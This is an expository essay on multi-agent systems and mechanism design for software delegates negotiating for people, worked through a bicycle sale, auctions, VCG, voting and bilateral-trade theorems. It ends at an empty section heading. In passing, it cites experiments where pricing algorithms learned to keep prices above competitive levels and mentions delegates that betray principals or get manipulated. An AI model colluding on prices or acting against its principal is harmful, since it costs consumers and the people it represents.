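# Multi-agent systems and mechanism design as foundations for AI that acts on behalf of people

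## What it means for software to act for a person

Software agents are programs that pursue goals with little supervision. Many act for people by comparing products, answering mail, arranging meetings, negotiating prices and making payments. The newer ones are mostly language-model agents, whose decisions and messages come from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The person or business they deal with often has an agent too. Two fields bear on whether such dealings serve the people behind them. Multi-agent systems, a branch of computer science, studies how to build programs that interact with one another and with people. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to write rules that lead self-interested parties to good outcomes.

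### A bicycle sale

Ana is selling a used bicycle and Ben is looking for one. Each has a software agent negotiate for them. Ana and Ben are the principals, the people for whom the agents act. Each agent is a delegate, which acts for one principal toward other parties. Ana's counterparty is the other side of the deal, here Ben and his delegate. She has told her delegate to take no less than $200, to sell by Friday, and to check with her before it agrees to payment in instalments. These instructions are the delegate's mandate, which sets out what she has authorised it to do, within what limits, and when it must ask her.

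The $200 is Ana's reservation value, the worst terms she would still accept. Ben's is $300. A sale at any price in between creates a surplus of $100, and the price only determines how they split it. Economists use a number, called utility, to represent how much a party values an outcome. If money is all that counts, a sale at price *p* gives Ana a utility of *p* − 200 and Ben 300 − *p*, while no sale gives each of them zero. Neither knows the other's limit, and only Ana knows that the gears slip in the rain. Most of the difficulty comes from such private information.

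The delegates also need a protocol, the rules for who may make an offer and when. Suppose each submits one price in secret. If Ben's delegate names at least as much as Ana's, the bicycle sells at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise there is no sale. Delegates that named their owners' true limits, $200 for Ana and $300 for Ben, would trade at $250. But against a bid of $300, Ana's delegate does better by naming $290, which raises the price to $295. Ben's delegate can likewise get a lower price by bidding less than $300.

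Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no party can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Honesty by both delegates is not an equilibrium here. If both name the same price between $200 and $300, such as $240, that is an equilibrium, since a higher demand from Ana's delegate would prevent the sale and a lower one would cut her price. A demand of $400 against an offer of $100 is also an equilibrium, because neither delegate can rescue the sale alone on terms its principal would accept. The $100 of surplus is then lost.

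### Two research traditions

A multi-agent systems researcher would start with the delegates. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how AI researchers traditionally modelled a single agent that acts, observes what changed, updates its beliefs and decides what to do next. They treated other agents as part of the environment. To study groups, researchers needed models in which the other agents also have beliefs and make decisions. With such a model, Ana's delegate can take into account that accepting very quickly would arouse suspicion.

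Some of this work concerns teams, whose members share an overarching goal, but it also covers coordination without a shared goal, as when a self-driving car and a pedestrian need to avoid each other. Communication can be a problem because messages take up the recipient's attention. Without information about whether the driver still plans to stop at the pharmacy, a driver-assistance system cannot determine whether a traffic warning for that route would be helpful or a nuisance. Gal and Grosz report that in their own negotiation experiments, altruism and selfishness affected which offers people accepted, and agents that took such traits into account outperformed agents that played the equilibrium strategies of game theory. A delegate may therefore need a different approach when negotiating with Ben in person than when negotiating with his software.

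A lesson of the early work was that builders have to design agents for collaboration from the start and cannot add the ability later. *CooperBench* (January 2026), which tested language-model coding agents, lends this some support. It found that agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. The models it tested are no longer the newest, but the result shows that an agent can be good at a task without being good at sharing it.

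In mechanism design, the designer chooses the rules and takes the participants' aims as given. *Computational-Mechanism Design* (Dash, Jennings and Parkes, 2003) sets out the standard model. Each participant *i* has a private type θᵢ, which determines its utility uᵢ(θᵢ, *o*) for every outcome *o*. A mechanism is a pair (Σ, *g*), where Σ is the set of actions open to the participants and *g* is the rule that turns their chosen actions into an outcome, including any payments. In the bicycle protocol, Σ contains the prices a delegate may submit and *g* is the midpoint rule. The designer chooses Σ and *g*, works out how rational participants would behave in equilibrium, and checks whether the result has the desired properties.

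Two such properties come up often. Efficiency means that the outcome has the highest total value to the participants, so the bicycle should go to Ben whenever he values it more than Ana does. Individual rationality means that nobody is worse off for having taken part. A rule that always gave Ben the bicycle for $150 would be efficient in this case, but Ana would be worse off under it and so would not take part. The failed sale, with an asking price of $400 and an offer of $100, is inefficient, although it leaves neither of them worse off than if they had not taken part.

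Rules can also lead one side to reveal what it would rather conceal. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) distinguishes screening, where the less informed party sets up the interaction so that the other reveals what it knows, from signalling, where the informed party volunteers it. A warranty on a used vehicle is a signal because it costs the seller of a bad vehicle more. If Ben's delegate asks for a month's guarantee on the gears, Ana's answer will be informative whether she agrees or refuses.

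The word "agent" causes some confusion between the fields. In mechanism design, it usually means the participant whose own preferences count, so the model does not distinguish between Ana and her software.

### How the two fields met

In *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, Varian (1995) explained mechanism design to readers interested in electronic commerce. He credited Leonid Hurwicz's 1973 article on resource allocation with laying out the field's framework. Critics had long faulted game theory for assuming that people are "hyper-rational", and Varian suggested that the assumption might fit software better because of its computing power.

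He also saw two dangers. A buying agent must hold the highest price its owner will pay, and a seller who discovers that price can capture the whole surplus with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Records of past purchases might reveal it even if the agent does not. On the selling side, suppose that Ana's delegate accepts any offer above $200. A buyer can start at zero and raise the offer a dollar at a time until the delegate sells the bicycle for $201, which follows Ana's instructions but serves her badly.

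Varian's remedy was to change the rules. In a Vickrey auction bidders submit sealed bids, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder then does best by bidding their true value, whatever the others do (economists call such a mechanism strategyproof), so a delegate has no need to hide that value. Bidders must still trust the auctioneer, who, as Dash and colleagues point out, could announce a false second price to raise revenue. Carelessly written rules also do damage. Varian's example is Australia's 1993 sale of satellite-television licences, in which a company called Ucom won one licence with a bid of A$212 million and then defaulted. Ucom had also made the next-highest bid, and after further defaults it paid A$117 million.

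Designers of network protocols had assumed that computers follow instructions unless they are faulty or malicious. Nisan and Ronen observed in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001, first presented in 1999) that computers on the Internet belong to different people and will likely do what benefits their owners. They took the term "agent" from distributed AI research and credited that field, including Rosenschein and Zlotkin's work on negotiation, with bringing mechanism design into computing.

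One of Nisan and Ronen's examples is a message that must cross a network whose links have different owners. Finding the cheapest route requires knowing what each link costs to use, which only its owner knows. If owners were paid whatever cost they stated, they would have reason to exaggerate. Nisan and Ronen instead pay the owner of each link on the chosen route the cost of the cheapest route that avoids that link, minus the cost of the rest of the chosen route. Suppose the chosen route costs 5, including 2 for one link, and the cheapest route without that link costs 9. The rest of the chosen route costs 3, so the link's owner receives 9 − 3 = 6. The owner's reported cost does not enter this calculation, so exaggerating it can only lose the owner the business.

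In a 2003 article subtitled "A Call to Arms", Dash and colleagues asked designers of multi-agent systems to learn mechanism design because, when agents represent parties with different goals, a designer can impose the protocol but not the strategies. They also called the existing theory "beautiful but brittle". It assumed unlimited computing power, free and faultless communication, and a fixed set of participants.

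In their view, economists also could not solve the incentive problem and leave the rest to programmers. In an auction where bidders want bundles of items, for example, finding the best allocation can require an impractical amount of computation, so an engineer would naturally substitute a good approximation. Bidders may then profit by misreporting their values to correct for the approximation's errors, which removes their reason to be honest. Computational difficulty can also help, for example when a designer makes a harmful strategy too hard to compute.

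Dash and colleagues disagreed with Varian about how rational software agents are, holding that their rationality is always limited. Language models have reopened the question. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) accept that AI systems optimise, but add that nobody can be sure what they are optimising. A survey of the field, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), describes the change for theory as a shift from a utility maximiser with given preferences to a learning system.

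### Dividing the work

The older theory required an agent's type to mirror its owner's, but could not ensure that it did. Dash and colleagues list this among their open challenges. Suppose a bicycle is worth $300 to Ben, but his delegate wrongly concludes that he would pay $350 and bids that amount in a Vickrey auction where the best rival bid is $320. The delegate wins and Ben pays $320, which is $20 more than the bicycle is worth to him, even though the auction has worked as its theory predicts.

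The combined approach therefore divides the work between the delegate and the rules. The delegate has to know its principal's wishes, act on them competently and stay loyal, while the rules have to reward honest and competent action. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues list nearly the same qualities for the delegate in *The Coasean Singularity?*, where they predict that consumers will want "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful agents".

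A delegate learns what its principal wants through preference elicitation, which means asking questions or observing choices. This is much harder for some principals than for others. Shahidi and colleagues contrast someone selling a house, who mostly trades price against speed, with a buyer, who may care about dozens of features at once. Similarly, Ana can state her wishes in a sentence, while Ben's involve frame size, brakes, weight and looks. Elicitation can fail because Ben cannot state everything he wants, or because the delegate misreads what he does state. Since no instructions cover every case, a delegate must also recognise when to stop and ask.

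Good rules reduce the skill a delegate needs. Under a strategyproof mechanism, the delegate only has to report the person's preferences accurately. Shahidi and colleagues expect that delegates may in turn make some mechanisms practical that had been attractive only in theory, because preferences would be easier to elicit.

Rules help much less when a delegate misunderstands or betrays its principal. Hadfield and Koh examine what happens to prices when AI agents shop with imperfect knowledge of people's preferences. Market prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero. Even then, an individual buyer may get the wrong bundle of goods. Prices lose this protection if the agents systematically favor certain marketplaces or a third party manipulates the agents.

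### Rules, advocates or cooperation

Researchers disagree about which part of this arrangement to rely on most. Some want to start with the market's rules. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) argues for making mechanisms explicit, transparent and open to formal reasoning before studying how AI agents behave in them. The practical appeal is that nobody has to inspect every delegate. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) takes an experimental approach, comparing markets where language-model agents negotiate freely with markets where a central procedure matches them. However, whoever writes the rules may have a stake in the outcome.

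The case for strong advocates rests on this worry. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish a representative, who acts for one principal as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who moves between several. Today's digital platforms are go-betweens that pursue their own interests and shape the dealings they host. eBay, for instance, prohibits users from swapping contact details and detects attempts to do so. An agent under a platform's control could steer Ben toward sellers who buy advertising. Kapoor and colleagues propose that people use agents that act exclusively for them and run on their own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. They concede that such agents would still depend on some matchmaking service, so the question of rules remains.

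Even perfectly loyal delegates can produce a result that their principals don't want. A principal often gains by sending a bargainer who is less eager for a deal, and software makes such a bargainer easy to obtain. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom. If Ana tells her delegate to refuse anything under $280 and Ben tells his to refuse anything over $220, the delegates will follow their instructions and lose a sale that both principals wanted. The principals are therefore playing a meta-game when they choose their instructions, before the delegates meet.

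Others would build agents to cooperate. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, call the relation between a person and a machine "vertical", because the person's wishes have priority, and the relation between several principals "horizontal". They want more work on horizontal relations, including the understanding, communication, commitment and institutions that help parties improve their joint welfare. They argue that pure conflict is rare, since of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Cooperative delegates might discover that Ana owns a lock she no longer needs and that Ben would gladly buy it.

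Joint welfare is no guide to the price, though. Sales at $210 and $290 both create $100 of surplus, but the difference matters to Ana. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge, and Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. It is also doubtful that a cooperative disposition would last. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) placed current frontier models in a simulated economy and found that changing how the task was framed, or what role was suggested to the agent, could dramatically alter their behaviour. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, tries to address part of this problem by benchmarking mechanisms outside the agents that might sustain cooperation among them.

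For Ana and Ben, better rules look like the most promising way to stop bluffing and the least promising way to correct a delegate that has misunderstood its principal.

### Kinds of evidence

Proofs can show that participants do best by being honest under a given rule, or that no rule can achieve several goals together, in every case that satisfies the assumptions. They can also show what happens when Ana and Ben choose how stubborn their delegates will be. Experiments are needed to test whether a real delegate satisfies the assumptions.

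Tournaments between negotiating programs show which strategies succeed against which opponents. The organisers usually supply the preferences, so researchers need separate laboratory studies with people to study how a program learns what Ana wants. Bargaining tests on language-model agents measure narrower aspects of competence and loyalty, such as whether a delegate respects its limit and keeps the $200 secret under pressure. In simulated markets, researchers can isolate the effect of the rules by varying them while holding the models fixed, but no real buyer or seller gains or loses anything.

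Trials with real principals can show whether people are content with the goods they get and the prices. Systems in commercial use provide evidence on a larger scale and with real money, though it is often hard to know how the same people would have fared without them. Legal sources cover what duties a delegate's provider and user have, and who bears the loss if Ana's delegate sells the bicycle for $20 or assures Ben that the gears are fine.

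## What mathematics proves about the rules agents meet under

A proof about a mechanism starts from a model of what the participants know and want. In a direct mechanism, each participant *i* has a private type θᵢ, such as Ben's price limit, and reports it truthfully or not. An operator then applies two rules to the reports. The outcome rule *x* determines what happens, such as who gets the bicycle. The payment rule *t* determines what each participant pays, and a negative payment means the participant receives money.

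If the outcome is worth vᵢ(*x*, θᵢ) dollars to participant *i*, its utility is vᵢ(*x*, θᵢ) − tᵢ. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear. They imply that an extra dollar matters as much to a participant after a large payment as after a small one. This is a reasonable assumption when someone is buying a bicycle, but less so when they are buying a house.

This notation gives exact forms of strategyproofness, efficiency and individual rationality, and of a fourth property, budget balance:

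- A mechanism is strategyproof if, for every participant *i* and whatever the others report, reporting θᵢ gives *i* at least as much utility as any other report would.
- It is efficient if *x* maximises the sum of the participants' values, Σᵢ vᵢ(*x*, θᵢ).
- It is individually rational if an honest participant's utility never falls below what staying out would give, usually zero.
- It is budget balanced if the payments add up to zero, so that no outsider has to put money in or can take any out. A weaker version only forbids a deficit.

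A rule under which Ana always keeps her bicycle and no money changes hands has all of these properties except efficiency. Adding efficiency without losing one of the others is difficult.

### Honest bidding in a second-price auction

Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 7 and 4. In a second-price (or Vickrey) auction, if all three bid honestly, the bidder who values the item at 10 wins it, pays 7 and gains 3.

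Raising the bid, or lowering it to 8, would not help the bidder with a value of 10, because any bid above 7 wins at a price of 7. A bid below 7 would lose the item and the gain of 3. The bidder with a value of 7 could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7. The bidder with a value of 4 would also have to pay 10 to win, a loss of 6.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *b* be the highest rival bid. A bidder with value *v* who wins pays *b* and gains *v* − *b*, so their own bid affects only whether they win. Bidding *v* wins exactly when *v* is greater than *b*, which is when buying is worthwhile. An honest bidder never pays more than *v*, so the auction is individually rational.

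If winners paid their own bids instead, the bidder with a value of 10 would want to bid just over 7 and would have to guess the highest rival bid. Varian gives an example of a wrong guess. One bidder values an item at 2 and believes that the only rival values it at ½, so it bids slightly more than ½. The rival actually values the item at 1 and can win by bidding more than the first bidder did, in which case the item doesn't go to the bidder who values it most.

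The second-price rule does not maximise the seller's revenue. Varian mentions that New Zealand's government sold radio spectrum by second-price auction "with unfortunate results" because it had set no minimum price. An auctioneer who learns from honest bids that the winner would have paid 10 could also set a minimum price of 9 next time, and a bidder who expects this has a reason to bid less today. The proof covers a single sale to bidders who know their values, and it does not automatically extend to learning programs that adjust their bids over many auctions.

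### Paying for the loss one causes

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends the second-price rule to almost any joint decision. Participants report how much they value each possible outcome, and the operator picks the outcome *x*\* with the highest total reported value. Each participant then pays the loss that its presence imposes on the others. A lecture on mechanism design, the University of Waterloo's *Multiagent Systems*, gives the formula as

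tᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x⁻ⁱ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x\*)

where x⁻ⁱ is the outcome the operator would have chosen without participant *i*. The first sum is what the others would have had in *i*'s absence, and the second is what they have now. In the auction above, the other bidders would have had a value of 7 without the winner and have nothing with the winner there, so the winner pays 7.

Varian works through a sale of three identical units to two bidders. The first bidder values successive units at 10, 8 and 5, and the second at 9, 7 and 6. The best allocation gives the first bidder two units, worth 18 to them, and the second bidder one unit, worth 9. Without the first bidder, the second would have received all three units, worth 22, so the first pays 22 − 9 = 13. Without the second bidder, the first would have received all three, worth 23, so the second pays 23 − 18 = 5. Their net gains are 5 and 4.

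To see why honesty is best, subtract the payment from participant *i*'s value. The result is

[vᵢ(x\*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x\*)] − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x⁻ⁱ)

Participant *i* cannot affect the last sum, because the operator computes it without *i*'s report. The expression in brackets is the total value of the outcome to everyone, counting *i*'s true value and the others' reported values. If *i* reports honestly, the operator maximises this total, so *i* cannot do better by lying.

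According to the same lecture, the only other payment rules that make an efficient mechanism strategyproof are those that add to each participant's VCG payment an amount that depends only on the others' reports. A designer who wants both properties therefore has little choice of payment rule, and VCG has some awkward features.

One problem with VCG is that it can run a deficit. Suppose Ana would accept no less than $200 for the bicycle and Ben would pay no more than $300. Under VCG, Ben would pay $200, the value that Ana gives up, and Ana would receive $300, the value that she makes possible for Ben. Somebody else would have to supply the missing $100, which equals the whole surplus from the sale.

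VCG also assumes that each participant bids under only one identity. Suppose one bidder will pay 10 for two adjoining theatre seats and a rival values the pair at 8. If both bid honestly, the first bidder gets the seats for 8. If the rival instead poses as two people who each bid 9 for a single seat, their combined bid of 18 wins. Each pays 10 − 9 = 1, so the rival gets both seats for 2. Software makes it easy to create extra identities, so an operator who relies on VCG also has to check who the delegates represent.

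### Letting the operator do the strategy

Many mechanisms, such as haggling or the midpoint rule for the bicycle, reward bluffing. Under the revelation principle, the outcomes of any equilibrium of any mechanism can also be reached by a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), on the economics prize for Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, credits the philosopher Allan Gibbard with the first version of the principle, in 1973. Several researchers, including Maskin and Myerson, later extended it.

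The proof is short, and the midpoint rule illustrates it. Suppose each party's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $100 and $400, independently of the other's, and each party knows only its own limit and these odds. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) reports an equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found for this situation. On a scale where $100 is 0 and $400 is 1, a seller with limit *s* asks for ⅔*s* + ¼ and a buyer with limit *b* offers ⅔*b* + 1/12. Ana, whose limit is $200, therefore asks for about $242. Ben, whose limit is $300, offers about $258, and the bicycle sells for $250.

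Suppose that an operator collects the two limits in confidence, calculates the $242 and the $258 itself, and applies the midpoint rule. The bicycle again sells for $250. Ben's delegate can't gain by reporting a limit of $280. The operator would then submit the offer that suits a buyer with that limit. If that offer were better for Ben, his delegate would already have preferred it in the original game, and the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

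The principle therefore suggests a very simple delegate that finds out what its principal wants and reports it. Varian drew this conclusion for software in 1995, when he wrote that there is nothing to gain or lose by communicating more than the essentials. In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, an interview with Harvard's engineering school, David Parkes gave online advertising as a working example. Advertisers tell a search engine their goals and budgets, and its algorithms do the rest.

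The result depends on conditions that a real delegate may not meet. Participants have to know their own preferences, since someone who is mistaken about them will honestly report the wrong figure. They also have to trust the operator, who in the bicycle example learns that Ben would have paid up to $300. An operator secretly working for Ana could use that fact, whereas under the original midpoint rule it would see only his offer of $258. The theory also ignores the effort of communicating, although a full report of someone's preferences can be extremely long.

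The operator in the example also had to know the odds to choose the right bluffs. If limits really ranged from $150 to $600, its calculations would be off and an honest report might no longer be Ben's best choice. A strategyproof mechanism avoids this weakness because honesty is best whatever the other participants' values are. The Nobel Prize account points out another problem, which is that a mechanism can have several equilibria. The revelation principle guarantees that honesty is one of them, but not that participants will end up there.

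### Choosing among three or more options

Delegates will often have to choose something together, such as a meeting day, without paying one another. Suppose five delegates each vote for one of three days, the day with the most votes wins, and ties go to the earlier day. Two rank Monday first and two rank Tuesday first. The fifth ranks Wednesday first, Tuesday second and Monday last. If all vote honestly, Monday wins on the tie-break. The fifth delegate can do better for its principal by voting for Tuesday, which then wins by three votes to two.

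Other voting rules are also vulnerable to strategic voting, as had long been conjectured. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proved this, and Mark Satterthwaite reached the result independently. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers any rule that chooses among three or more options without using chance, provided that each option can win and participants may rank the options in any order. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one participant's favourite always wins.

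Relaxing any one of these conditions makes a strategyproof rule possible. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof. Drawing one delegate at random and adopting its favourite also makes honesty the best strategy, although it can impose an eccentric choice on everyone. If payments are allowed and participants have quasi-linear preferences, VCG is also strategyproof.

The best-known way around this limit is to restrict the preferences people can have. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as the starting time of a meeting, and each person has an ideal time and likes other times less the further they are from it, whether earlier or later. Such preferences are called single-peaked. If five people's ideal times are 9, 10 and 11 a.m. and 2 and 4 p.m., and the meeting is set at the median, it starts at 11 a.m. The person who prefers 4 p.m. cannot bring the meeting closer to that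 time by lying. Naming 6 p.m. would leave the median at 11 a.m., and naming a time before 11 a.m. would make the meeting earlier. If the meeting were set at the average instead, the same person could make it later by naming 6 p.m.

*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) identified all the rules of this kind that are strategyproof and efficient and treat participants equally, when participants report only their favourite. Each rule takes the median of the participants' votes and some fixed votes, which must be fewer than the participants. For example, with five people and four fixed votes at the earliest possible time, the meeting takes place at the earliest time that anyone names. A designer can therefore favour early or late meetings without giving anyone a reason to lie.

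Preferences over meeting times are not always single-peaked. Someone with a lunch appointment may be happy to meet at 11 or at 2 but not at noon, which gives two peaks. Moulin also noted that the idea does not extend directly to choices along two dimensions, such as a time and a place.

Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, doubt that the difficulty of computing a good lie gives much protection against manipulation, because the known results show only that manipulation is hard in the worst case. It may be easy in typical cases, and a program can search for opportunities to manipulate for longer than a person can.

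### One buyer and one seller

Under the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, private information can prevent worthwhile trades even when agents can pay each other. The theorem concerns one seller and one buyer whose price limits are private and independent of each other. If the ranges of possible limits overlap, and every value in each range has some chance of occurring, no mechanism can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless it receives a subsidy or leaves someone expecting to lose by taking part.

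The theorem requires only that honesty be best on average when the other party is honest. This property, called Bayesian incentive compatibility, is weaker than strategyproofness, which makes the theorem a stronger result. By the revelation principle, the theorem also applies to the equilibria of every other kind of bargaining, including a thousand rounds of haggling by software.

The reason is that the mechanism must make honesty at least as profitable as lying. A seller with a low limit can pretend to have a slightly higher one, so the mechanism must leave that seller enough profit to make the pretence pointless. The same goes for a buyer with a high limit. For Ana and Ben, with limits again spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite's equations imply that these profits average 1 − (*b* − *s*) per sale. The surplus from each sale is *b* − *s*, so it can cover these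 profits only if *b* − *s* averages at least ½ across the sales that take place.

If a sale took place whenever *b* exceeded *s*, the average gap would be only ⅓. The scheme would fall short by ⅓ per sale, and a sale would happen half the time, so it would need a subsidy of ⅙ on average. That equals the entire expected surplus, as the subsidy did when Ana and Ben used VCG.

To raise the average gap, the mechanism must exclude the sales that create the least value. If it requires a gap of at least *d*, the average gap becomes (1 + 2*d*)/3, which reaches ½ when *d* = ¼. The chance of a sale is then (1 − ¼)²/2 = 9/32. Multiplying this by the average gap of ½ gives an expected surplus of 9/64, or about 0.141, compared with an ideal of 1/6, or about 0.167. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other unsubsidised rule does better here. The midpoint rule achieves this maximum in the equilibrium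 that Chatterjee and Samuelson described, but it also has worse equilibria.

In the bicycle example, where the scale runs from $100 to $400, the required gap is $75. A sale goes ahead with limits of $200 and $300. If Ben's limit were $260, the sale would fail and $60 of surplus would be lost, even if neither delegate made a mistake.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also considered traders who could deal only through a broker that wanted to maximise its own profit. The broker would require a gap of ½, or $150. If Ana's limit were $200 and Ben's $380, it would pay her $230, charge him $350 and keep $120. This gives some mathematical support to the worry that a platform that writes the rules will write them in its own favour.

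Under a simpler rule, a third party sets a price in advance, say $250, and each side accepts or refuses it. Neither side has any reason to lie, whatever it believes about the other. The table compares the rules.

| Rule | When the bicycle sells | Expected surplus | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal rule, with an average subsidy of $50 | Ben's limit is above Ana's | $50.00 | 100% |
| Best rule without a subsidy | Ben's limit is at least $75 above Ana's | $42.19 | 84% |
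| Fixed price of $250 | Ana's limit is below $250 and Ben's is above it | $37.50 | 75% |
| Broker maximising its profit | Ben's limit is at least $150 above Ana's | $25.00, half of it the broker's | 50% |

In this case, full strategyproofness costs less than $5 of expected surplus compared with the best unsubsidised rule. Losses can be larger under other distributions of limits. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best unsubsidised mechanism always secures at least half of the ideal surplus when the limits are independent, and that for some distributions it secures barely more than half. Earlier work had placed this worst-case share between 0.317 and 0.736.

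Fixed prices have no such guaranteed minimum. Liu and colleagues cite a proof by Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson that, under some technical conditions, any strategyproof trading mechanism with a balanced budget amounts to posting a price, possibly one chosen at random. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) cites a result that no deterministic mechanism of this type can guarantee any constant share of the ideal surplus. A fixed price does guarantee half of that surplus if the buyer's median value is above the seller's and the price lies between the two medians.

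When the two limits can be correlated and the budget must balance, even mechanisms that are only Bayesian incentive compatible lose their guaranteed share. This is a serious restriction for goods with a public resale price. For example, if Ana and Ben have both looked up what similar bicycles sell for, their limits will tend to rise and fall together.

The theorem leaves several options open to people who build delegates. Efficient trade becomes possible if someone pays a subsidy, or if the parties agree to take part before they know their limits and accept that they may later regret it. The loss also shrinks toward zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Finally, the theorem holds only if the distribution of limits has no gaps. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose limit is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose limit is either 0 or 3, where a price of 2 produces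 every worthwhile sale.

In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia challenge the assumption of quasi-linear preferences. They show that two parties with private information can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough, and they argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough. Their objection seems more likely to matter for large purchases, such as houses, than for smaller ones, such as bicycles.

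### When the best outcome is too hard to find

VCG is strategyproof only if the operator finds the outcome with the highest total value. In a combinatorial auction, where participants bid on bundles of items, finding that outcome is NP-complete, so no method can solve every large case in a reasonable time unless P equals NP, which is an open question. Dash and colleagues' warning about approximations therefore applies to any operator who uses one and keeps the VCG payment formula.

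In a sale of two items, A and B, one bidder wants both and values the pair at 10. Two others want a single item each, one A and the other B, and each values its item at 8. The best allocation gives the items to the single-item bidders, for a total value of 16. If the operator instead uses a greedy method, accepting the highest bid first and then any others that still fit, the pair goes to the bidder who wants both. Without that bidder, the others would have received a total value of 16, so the VCG formula charges the bidder 16 for a pair it values at 10.

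The winner would have done better to bid 7 and lose. Or the bidder who wants A could bid 11, win it ahead of the bid for the pair, and pay only 10 − 8 = 2. Either lie would lead the operator to the best allocation. Nisan and Ronen observe that improving the allocation is generally the only reason to lie in such a mechanism, because a participant's gain still rises and falls with total value. But each participant must guess what the others will do, and several such lies at once can make the outcome worse.

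Nisan and Ronen proved that any reasonable allocation method for combinatorial auctions must find the exact optimum to be strategyproof with VCG payments, so a better approximation is not enough. They call a method reasonable if it gives an item that only one bidder wants to that bidder. For a broad class of problems that involve assigning tasks at the lowest cost, any strategyproof method that uses VCG payments but does not always find the optimum sometimes produces results arbitrarily far from it.

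Different payments can help in special cases. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham showed in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* that greedy allocation can be strategyproof for bidders who each want one particular bundle, if each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. In the example, the bidder who wants the pair would pay 8 and gain 2 by bidding honestly. These payments restore honesty, but the allocation is still inefficient, worth only 10 instead of 16.

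Nisan and Ronen propose a different remedy, the second-chance mechanism. A participant that suspects a lie would improve the outcome reports its true values and separately submits an "appeal", an alternative set of inputs for the algorithm. The operator tries the alternative and adopts it only if it raises total value. A participant then has a reason to lie only if it knows of a lie that its appeal could not test. This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness, but it suits software delegates, which can easily write and submit appeals.

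Another obstacle is the amount of information that participants must send, which faster computers would not reduce. Thirty items can form more than a billion bundles, and a bidder may value each one differently. That is also far more values than a person could tell a delegate. Qiu (2026) explains in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* that exact maximisation, and therefore VCG, needs communication that grows exponentially with the number of items for most standard families of preferences. The exception is gross substitutes, where raising the price of one item never makes a bidder want fewer of the others.

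Even this exception depends on how the other bidders behave. An auction can reduce communication by running in rounds and collecting only the information it needs from each bidder. But a rival can then react to what a bidder has revealed in a way that punishes honesty. Honesty is still best if the others follow their prescribed strategies, but may not be if they behave erratically or spitefully. Qiu proved that when honesty must be best whatever the others do, no deterministic mechanism with a manageable amount of communication can guarantee a good approximation, even for gross substitutes. The proof assumes that bidders never lose by taking part and that the mechanism never pays them.

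The distinction matters in practice for a delegate that meets unfamiliar software. The designer of a large auction may have to choose between a mechanism that is robust to badly built rival bidders and one that allocates the goods well.

### Whether delegates fit the assumptions

All these results concern participants who have stable preferences and pursue them without error. *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) describes much of AI research as an attempt to build such a participant, a synthetic version of the perfectly rational agent of economics. In the Harvard interview, though, Parkes said that perfect rationality would almost surely remain unattainable in many complex settings, and that machines might need their own economic theory.

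Language-model agents do not always behave as the theory assumes. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models behaved like textbook economic agents when choices involved risk or delay, possibly because their training data included economics textbooks. Where the models departed from the theory, they sometimes showed the same biases as people. A model that can describe the best strategy in a second-price auction may still not follow it when the auction takes the form of a chat about concert tickets.

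A proof can show what a departure from honesty would cost. If a principal values an item at 10 and the delegate bids 9 in a second-price auction, the principal loses nothing when the top rival bid is 7, but misses a gain of 0.50 when it is 9.50. How often a given delegate makes such mistakes, and under what instructions, has to be tested by experiment.

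## What mathematics proves about sending an agent in one's place

In theorems about mechanisms, a principal and its delegate count as one party. In the meta-game, where principals choose their delegates' instructions, the two are separate parties, so a rule can make honesty the best strategy for a delegate and still give the principal a reason to mislead that delegate.

This can happen because a delegate's instructions may change what the other side does. The economist Thomas Schelling described the advantage of limiting one's own options in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose Ana's delegate cannot accept less than $280, and Ben's delegate knows it. Ben would pay up to $300, so he gains $20 by agreeing to $280 and nothing by refusing. If Ana bargained in person, Ben could hold out for a lower price, since she gains from any price above $200.

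### Two owners and their managers

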